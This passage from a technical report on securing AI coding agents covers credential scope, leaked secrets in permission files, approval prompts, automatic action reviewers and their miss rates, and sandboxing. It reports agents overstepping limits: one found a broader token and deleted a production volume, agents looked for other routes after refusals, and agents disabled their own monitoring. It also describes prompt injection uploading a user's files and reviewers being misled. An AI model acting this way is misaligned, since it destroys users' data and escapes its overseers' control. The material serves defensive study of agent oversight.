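The two accounts of the backups also differ. Crane understood from Railway's documentation that it stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so deleting the volume deleted its backups too. Abdelwahab explains that the request also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. PocketOS could not see or use those copies, and for more than a day it had to plan as though they didn't exist.

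Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has now added the same delay for programs. The delay protects volumes deleted through Railway, whether or not the token is too broad, but it doesn't cover deletions inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer had deleted tables with a database command and hoped for the same rescue. A reply explained that Railway's safeguards cover only deletions of the volume itself. An agent with a database password could therefore cause damage that the new delay would not help undo.

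Crane also asks for confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval through a separate channel. Such a step would have helped here, but the agent could not have made the request without access to the token.

### Secrets that approvals leave behind

PocketOS had stored its token deliberately and forgotten how much access it gave. Developers can also save credentials in files without noticing. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it can save the exact command as a permission rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the command contains a database password, the password is saved with it. The developer may then publish the file with the rest of the project.

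In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 2,539 such secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*). The total includes secrets in older versions of files and saved transcripts of agent sessions, as well as those in current approval files. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the personal settings file, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Another 298 files with secrets were shared settings files, which teams publish on purpose.

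Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. One of the secrets was the owner password of a medical-records database. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, so how many an attacker could have used is unknown, though one company confirmed that its key had been live. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days, and a token that expired after an hour would have been useless for almost all of that time.

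The risk grows as people approve more commands. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with newer Claude models, which suggests that the harness causes it rather than the model.

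An earlier study by the security company Lakera looked at software packages, which developers publish for others to install. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of about 46,500 packages contained the settings file, and 33 of those files held live credentials. That is about one in 13, a much higher share than Apiiro found. The number of files is small, and package publishers may handle credentials more often than most GitHub users.

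Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that the file was meant to stay on the developer's computer and that Claude Code automatically tells Git, the version-control program, to ignore it. He concluded that people had created and committed these files by hand. That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, because in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. The ignore rule also applies only on one user's computer, and it has no effect once someone has committed the file.

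Cherny also recommended scanning repositories for secrets. Scanning helps, but two common scanners together missed 215 of the 1,122 files. These tools mainly look for keys with a recognisable format, but a database password can look like an ordinary word. Anthropic is considering adding a basic scan to Claude Code.

Deleting the file from a project leaves the secret in the project's history and in other people's copies, so developers should replace every affected key before cleaning up. To prevent new leaks, they can refer to a secret by the name of an environment variable. The saved rule then contains only the name, although the agent's commands can still read the variable. Cornelißen also suggests approving a pattern of commands instead of one exact command. That avoids saving the arguments, but it lets the agent run more commands without asking.

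### Official guidance on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun working out how existing rules for identity and access should apply to agents. In a draft paper from February 2026, Booth and colleagues offer more questions than instructions. They ask how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, how organisations should issue and revoke its keys, and how to apply least privilege to it. They propose a demonstration project within companies, with software development and deployment as one of three possible uses. Agents from untrusted outside sources are not part of the initial scope.

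The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting more. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term these agencies now use for AI. The centre plans to produce a practice guide with example configurations built in its laboratories. In the meantime, NIST has started a series of articles on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

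Advice on tokens in general is more settled. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and Booth and colleagues had already listed them among the guidelines they planned to apply to agents. In *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, Jadhav (2026) explains that the recommendations are for government agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A company can use them without waiting for rules specific to agents, since a service handles an agent's token much as it handles any other.

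NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses what to do when an agent exceeds its authority. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The practices include shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises "explicit or implicit" limits set by its operator. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit this definition, even though the token technically allowed it.

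### What tighter credentials cost

Short-lived tokens require a service to issue them, and someone has to run it. If it fails, pipelines and agents stop working when their current tokens expire. It is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can issue tokens for many systems. A large company probably has such a service already. For a developer with one small project, a narrow token with an expiry date may be more sensible, as long as the agent can't reach a broader key.

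Narrow scopes also interrupt work. An agent repairing a test may discover that it needs a private package stored somewhere its token doesn't cover, and a person then has to extend the access. A refusal can also lead the agent to look for another way to finish the task. At PocketOS, the trouble began when a credential didn't work and the agent found a stronger one. Narrowing the token an agent is supposed to use achieves little if a broader one remains in a nearby file.

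Many services continue to accept a revoked token until it expires, because they check its signature and expiry date without contacting the service that issued it. Checking with the issuer on every request solves this, but makes each request slower and dependent on another system. With this check, a thief can use a stolen token until it expires or until someone notices the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first. Otherwise, the thief can use it for roughly its remaining life.

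An agent may work for hours on one task, so a token with a very short lifetime can expire before the task is finished. If the harness renews the token automatically, the agent keeps its access until the session ends, and the short lifetime protects only against copies of the token that leave the session. The team can limit this by capping session length or requiring a person to approve renewals, but either may stop a legitimate task halfway through.

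Replacing a long-lived key is often harder, because every program that uses the key will fail until it has the new one. Teams that don't know which programs use a key tend to postpone replacing it. Giving each agent its own credential makes this easier, because the team can revoke one agent's access without interrupting the developer, the pipeline or the other agents.

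## Approval prompts, standing rules and automatic reviewers

The harness must decide whether to carry out each action the model requests, whatever credentials the agent holds. It can ask the user, apply a stored rule that matches the action, or have a second model judge the action. Many developers combine these methods, for example by letting an agent run tests without asking, forbidding it to publish code, and leaving everything else to a prompt or an automatic reviewer.

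### Approval prompts

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what Claude Code may do without asking in each mode. Manual mode allows only reading without approval, so Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it once, approve it and skip further prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. A bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts.

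An approval prompt helps only if the user understands the command and is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands, but the gap could have other causes. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem.

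To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment and knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

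This decline is known as approval fatigue. Each additional prompt can make the others less useful, so a team that wants people to catch dangerous actions should prompt them rarely. A sandbox can help by letting routine commands run without approval, because it limits what they can reach.

### Standing rules

A stored rule applies the same decision to every future command that matches it. In Claude Code, a rule for `npm test *` approves a project's test command with any options, since the asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits combined commands before checking them. If an agent joins a deletion to a permitted test command, the allow rule covers only the test. A deny rule blocks the whole command if any part matches.

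A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent do almost anything the developer's account can do. Python runs whatever code it receives, either in the command itself or in a file that the agent has just written. That code can delete folders, read stored keys, contact other machines or start any other program. A separate rule against the usual deletion command wouldn't prevent this, because Python code can delete files without using that command.

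The same problem affects other interpreters and many programs that start further programs. Anthropic gives the example of `devbox run`, which runs commands in a prepared development environment. The rule `devbox run *` also approves a deletion command placed after "run". A rule for one specific test command is much narrower, but it may still let the agent run a test it wrote itself.

Broad rules are common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice", but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

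OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file contained a standing approval for starting a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or prompts. Frequent prompts therefore encourage people to create exceptions that remove the protection altogether.

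### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

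Anthropic describes a fixed order of decisions, which has a few exceptions but works broadly as follows:

1. The harness applies the stored rules, except for broad allow rules such as the one for Python, which it sets aside on entering auto mode.
2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need it, and the first read outside the project prompts the user.
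3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action. These are mainly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Approving the next action resumes auto mode. In the first release of auto mode, the harness ended an unattended run at this point. Now it only refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

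Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52 real cases.

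The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Leaving out the explanations prevents them from influencing the classifier's decision, and leaving out the results protects it from instructions planted in files and web pages. But if an agent cancels a computing job by its number, and the owner's name appeared only in an earlier result, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

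Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. A user can lift some blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent may overwrite.

Users can also set limits in the conversation, such as "don't push". The harness doesn't store these as rules, so they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, while a deny rule stays in force.

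### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable reviewer for Codex in April 2026, with a narrower role. Codex runs in a sandbox, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it, such as writing outside the project or using a blocked network connection. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes who reviews a request but gives the agent no additional access. It is optional, and approval requests still go to the user by default.

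Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer can read the results of earlier commands and run its own read-only checks. It also takes the user's wishes into account, and OpenAI says it can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised that action clearly enough. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

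Auto-review depends heavily on the sandbox because it never examines an action that the sandbox already permits. If an agent may write to the project folder, for example, it can delete unfinished work there without review. Claude Code's classifier does review commands that would discard such work, and it receives information from the harness about whether the project has uncommitted changes in Git.

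In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far without an attacker's involvement, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases involving stolen secrets, outside uploads or hostile code. The refusal rate for prompt injection falls to 90.2% when the test also includes deletions and altered data, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

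### Comparing auto mode with human reviewers

Anthropic also gave auto mode the 1,053 dangerous commands from its study of testers. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The overlap with the testers' decisions was uneven:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking both the person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. For commands of this kind, a tired person's review adds almost no protection beyond the classifier's. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, so the study doesn't measure how much this protection would disrupt harmless work.

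A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that allowed the company to analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

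This evidence is closer to ordinary work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. People chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, serious harm would be equally common across all sessions in both modes.

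### The stress test with ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old branches and stored files. Their wording ranged from the name of one exact target to vague phrases such as "the stale jobs". An answer key for each request specified the targets the agent was allowed to change.

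The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected a forbidden target. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or about 20%. The same model completed 29.7% of tasks safely when run without approval prompts, and auto mode raised that share only to 32.8%.

Many actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. The test kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those records directly, and auto mode allows edits in the project without review. The test may exaggerate this gap for many projects, since a real storage service usually keeps its records elsewhere, but it is realistic for projects whose files control live systems. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 actions it did judge, or about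 70%.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions outside the permitted scope. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. The figures are also unstable. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

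Yang and colleagues then checked whether the reviewers could have known the right answers. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer.

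When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the miss rates on the same recorded actions fell sharply:

| Reviewer | Missed without stated limits | Missed with stated limits | Harmless actions blocked, without / with stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% / 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. It missed slightly more cases in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to complete its second-stage reviews and the harness treats a missing answer as a block.

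In 384 complete reruns with clear limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action outside the permitted scope. Claude Code's share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94%. These limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. Users would probably leave some out, but even a short statement of whose files an agent may delete seems worth adding.

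Missing information only partly excuses the reviewers' mistakes. When a request leaves ownership unclear, a reviewer can block the deletion until the user clarifies who the owner is. Anthropic's instructions for its classifier favour this kind of caution. Codex's reviewer also sometimes approved actions after classifying them as probably unauthorised by the user. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that their impact was small or reversible.

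### Why the figures differ

Published miss rates range from a few percent to more than 90% because the tests measure different things. The table lists the main results for actions under the original instructions.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real staff sessions | 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not part of this test |
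| Anthropic, study with paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Auto-review | Synthetic cases of agents going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 142 actions outside an ambiguous request | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions outside an ambiguous request | 54% | 37% |

Some dangerous actions are easier for a reviewer to recognise than others. Sending a password to an unknown address looks wrong in almost any session, but a reviewer must know who owns a job to distinguish cancelling a colleague's from cancelling one's own. A reviewer can therefore do well on planted dangerous commands and badly on ordinary operations with unclear limits.

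The 17% figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because each of the 52 cases behind it was an action that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

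Ji and colleagues counted every forbidden action that auto mode let through, including file edits that the classifier never reviewed. They warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the limits of what the user had authorised. Neither figure is a general error rate. The 81% is more relevant to an agent that manages shared systems on vague instructions, and the 17% to ordinary coding at a company like Anthropic.

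The choice greatly affects the estimated damage. In the shop example, an agent that could reach the production database had an upper bound of 480 repair hours a year. If every failure had to pass a reviewer that misses 17% of them, the bound would fall to about 82 hours. With a miss rate of 81%, it would be about 389 hours. Removing the database key reduced the bound from 480 hours to 8 without relying on anyone's judgement.

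### Objections to automatic review

Anthropic designed the study that favours its product, and it benefits when agents work with fewer interruptions. Outside companies took part in other tests. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This supports the claim that the improvement carries over to new attacks, although Anthropic arranged the work and published the results.

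In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so the models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks, and the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI's reviewer made a clearer difference in the same test, reducing the success rate of attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model from 19% to 5.8%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the companies' protected ones, which limits the comparison between companies.

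The testers also had little reason to protect the code, because it belonged to someone else. Developers might be more careful with their own database, so the 13.6% figure probably shouldn't be applied to all human review. But the testers knew about the evaluation, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic can also cite the real sessions, where manual approval did worse too, though that comparison has the weaknesses described above.

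How much an automatic reviewer helps depends largely on whether it replaces a careful human reviewer or a tired one. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review important changes to production.

A more basic objection is that one model is judging another, and the two may share weaknesses. The companies reply that an agent trying to finish a task may treat a restriction as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic's classifier also never receives the agent's arguments or the text that may have misled the agent. These differences help, but OpenAI's testers still misled its reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect such systems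 to give firm guarantees.

Automatic review is weakest when the harmful instruction appears to come from the user. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary access different defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call it was given when the instruction was in the user's message. Auto mode treats the user's request as authorisation, so it offers little protection if someone has tricked the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic has therefore made it a rule that the classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code to outsiders, even at the user's request.

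Agents can also misread a legitimate instruction. ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety checks (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Approval systems have failed to stop agents in other cases too.

Ordinary software can enforce permissions more reliably than a model when a team can define the permitted actions exactly. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models in agent software that leaves every authorisation decision to the model. When the models had no information about who had authorised what, they carried out most unauthorised requests. A check in the agent software blocked every unauthorised call, but it relied on the test's correct answers. A real team does not have these answers, so it has to decide in advance who may do what and keep an up-to-date record of those decisions.

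## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network filters

A sandbox sets limits in advance on every program that runs inside it, whereas a human or model reviewer has to judge each risky action correctly. How firm those limits are depends largely on what the sandbox shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open files or network connections, so they make system calls, which the kernel carries out or rejects. If a sandboxed program uses the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape.

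### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

A process sandbox runs a program on the host's own kernel but removes some of its access. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the program's actions against a set of rules. On Linux, Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system, containing only chosen folders. Landlock restricts the files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. OpenAI found no equivalent on Windows. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex therefore runs commands there under separate local accounts with reduced rights, and that firewall rules can control their network access.

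Process sandboxes start almost instantly and let the agent use the tools already on the developer's machine. Wang and Zheng (2026) combined Landlock and seccomp in Sandlock, a sandbox that needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to each command. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so longer delays would add up. But Sandlock relies on the host's kernel being secure, and Wang and Zheng recommend a stronger boundary for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

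A container also uses the host's kernel, but it has its own files, process list and network settings. Its files come from an image, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. Keys in the developer's home folder are invisible inside the container unless someone shares that folder with it. Ghosh (2026) warns in *Tracekit Box* that a flaw in the shared kernel affects every container on the machine. In a test in *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), an ordinary container slowed down as other containers used more memory, while a virtual machine was largely unaffected once it had started.

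Google's gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. Its Sentry component acts as a small kernel and handles most system calls itself, so code in the container has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. However, gVisor still relies on the host's operating system, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a virtual machine. gVisor also doesn't support some system calls, so certain programs won't run in it.

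A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. A micro-VM is a stripped-down version with a small kernel and few virtual devices. Code that takes over the kernel inside a micro-VM must still break through the hypervisor to reach the host. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker micro-VMs for this reason.

A full virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system and imitates more hardware, so it can run desktop software that a micro-VM can't. It also takes longer to boot and uses more memory. It isn't automatically safer than a micro-VM, because each extra virtual device adds code where an attacker might find a flaw.

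The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, *Nanvix* (2026) and *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), except the full virtual machine's, which is a rough estimate.

| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | What it stops | Start-up time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed software and any files the rules allow | Forbidden reads, writes and connections | 6–30 ms | Some tools fail under the rules |
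| Container | Kernel and any shared folders | Access to other files and processes on the host | About 300 ms | Someone has to build and update an image |
| Container with gVisor | Part of the kernel's work and any shared folders | The same, plus most direct contact with the host's kernel | 160–200 ms | Some programs don't run, and others run more slowly |
| Micro-VM | Hardware, hypervisor and any shared folders | Direct contact with the host's kernel | About 100 ms to 1 second, or 30–70 ms if prepared | Sharing files and network ports takes more work |
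| Full virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and any shared folders | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Several seconds or more | Uses the most memory and needs its own updates |

Micro-VM startup times vary widely mainly because the tests counted different steps. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* measured 94 milliseconds until the software inside a Firecracker micro-VM reported that it was ready, or 30 if the virtual network adapter and other parts already existed. *Nanvix* measured 1,055 milliseconds until a small web server inside the micro-VM answered its first request, including the time to boot Linux and set up the network. Starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine, reduced the time to 69 milliseconds. In the same test, gVisor took 161 milliseconds and an ordinary process took 3.

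Loading software can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had no copy of the image. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Restoring a snapshot that already had one of these packages in memory took less than half a second. For a team that keeps images or snapshots ready, speed is therefore a weak reason to choose a process sandbox over a micro-VM.

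Preparing everything in advance is difficult, though. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported previously unused packages after its first step. If a sandbox has no network access and one of those packages is missing, the agent gets stuck.

Many developers use no sandbox. Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents for *SideKernel* and found that 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 60% had never considered it. Current and former users complained most often about networking, setting up their tools again, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis treats the survey as informal because he recruited people through his own contacts and university. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may be lower.

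### How a sandbox handles a file and a connection

Suppose the shop's agent runs a test in Claude Code's process sandbox, with the default settings described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* as of May 2026. When the test tries to read a settings file in the project folder, the kernel checks the sandbox's rules and allows the read. If the test then tries to change a file in the developer's home folder, the kernel blocks the change, because sandboxed commands may write only in the working folder and its subfolders.

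The default rules for reading are much looser and let sandboxed commands read almost any file on the computer, so the test could also open the production key in the home folder. A developer can prevent this by denying the sandbox read access to everything in the home folder except the project. Rules that stop Claude Code's own file tools from reading a folder also apply to sandboxed commands, so a Python script running in the sandbox can't get around them.

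Next, the test needs to download a package:

1. The sandbox blocks direct connections to the internet. The test can send its request only through a local channel to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The proxy reads the name of the site and looks for it on the allowlist, the list of approved addresses.
3. If the site is on the list, the proxy opens the connection. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once or approve the site permanently. An administrator can have the proxy refuse unlisted sites without asking.
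4. The package passes through the proxy in encrypted form. The proxy knows which site the test named but can't read what the two exchange.

A proxy used this way is an egress filter, meaning it limits which outside addresses a program may contact. This one relies on the site name the program gives it. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an approved site and reach a different one through the same hosting network. To prevent this, a team can install a stricter proxy that decrypts the traffic, as in secret injection, and checks the real destination.

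Ghosh's design closes several other gaps. The agent runs in a micro-VM with no network card, so all its traffic must go through a proxy on the host. The proxy also looks up site names itself, because an agent that could do its own lookups could send out data hidden in the names, even if the filter blocked every ordinary connection. The proxy then connects to the exact address it checked, and it always refuses private addresses, including the one where a cloud machine can get its credentials.

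### Why a sandbox needs both limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, because an agent can use a gap in one to get around the other. If an agent can read a stored key and has unrestricted network access, it can send the key to a stranger. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can change a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as a terminal's startup script. The agent's code would then run with the developer's full access, including the network.

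A single exception can undo both limits. Some developers let a sandboxed agent use Docker, a common tool for running containers, by opening the local channel through which Docker receives commands. Docker runs outside the sandbox and can start a container with access to the host's files. Anthropic warns that opening this channel effectively gives the agent access to the host.

With both limits in place, Claude Code can run most commands without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, which makes approval fatigue less likely.

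The 84% reduction measures convenience rather than safety, since a sandboxed command can still delete unfinished work in the project folder. The reduction may also be smaller at other companies, whose developers may use different tools and approve different sites than Anthropic's do. For example, Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a team that relies on it will see more prompts or make more exceptions.

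### Three Anthropic products compared

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic compares the isolation in three of its products. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, the agent for general office work, used a virtual machine on the user's computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, as of May 2026 |
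|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Virtual machine with its own Linux kernel |
| Whose machine? | Anthropic's | The developer's | The user's |
| What the agent's code can damage | Temporary files on the server | The project folder | The folders the user has shared |
| Does safety depend on the user understanding commands? | No | Yes, when a command needs to leave the sandbox | No |
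| Cost in speed | Starting a container | Very little | Booting a virtual machine |

These choices depend on what each product has to protect and who uses it. On claude.ai, the agent cannot reach the user's files, and the main concern is to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another. Developers need an agent that works with their files and tools, and many can judge whether a command should run outside the sandbox. Office workers usually can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

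In Cowork's first version, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside program could exempt a command from the sandbox. Claude Code has such a program, and a tired user or a planted instruction can lead it to make an exception. But when Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

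Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still contains any code the agent runs. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent's own file changes and web requests in local sessions run directly on the user's computer. Cowork's permission system, rather than the virtual machine, limits these actions, so a flaw in that system could expose files that the original virtual machine would have hidden.

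Users can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with write access but no right to delete. The last option doesn't fully protect documents, since an agent can still overwrite them. Cowork has to check where a shortcut leads before approving a path, because a shortcut inside a shared folder could otherwise give access to a private file elsewhere.

Cowork has changed again since May, and new sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default. Local sessions remain for existing desktop installations. Each cloud session has a temporary sandbox, and all its traffic passes through a filter that the sandbox can't change. Work on local files goes through Anthropic's desktop app, which limits the agent to the folders the user has connected.

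### What an approved address allows

In the Cowork attack described earlier, the network filter worked as designed but let Claude upload a user's documents to the attacker's account. The filter checked only the destination address, and it allowed the service that Cowork needs to reach the model. That service also stores files for anyone with an API key.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives an agent access to every function there. If the shop's team approves its code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, the agent can also reach the pages for publishing code and posting comments. A team therefore has to ask what anyone could do at an address, with any account, before approving it.

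Anthropic's fix is a proxy that checks both a request's destination and whose account it uses, accepting only the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the agent.

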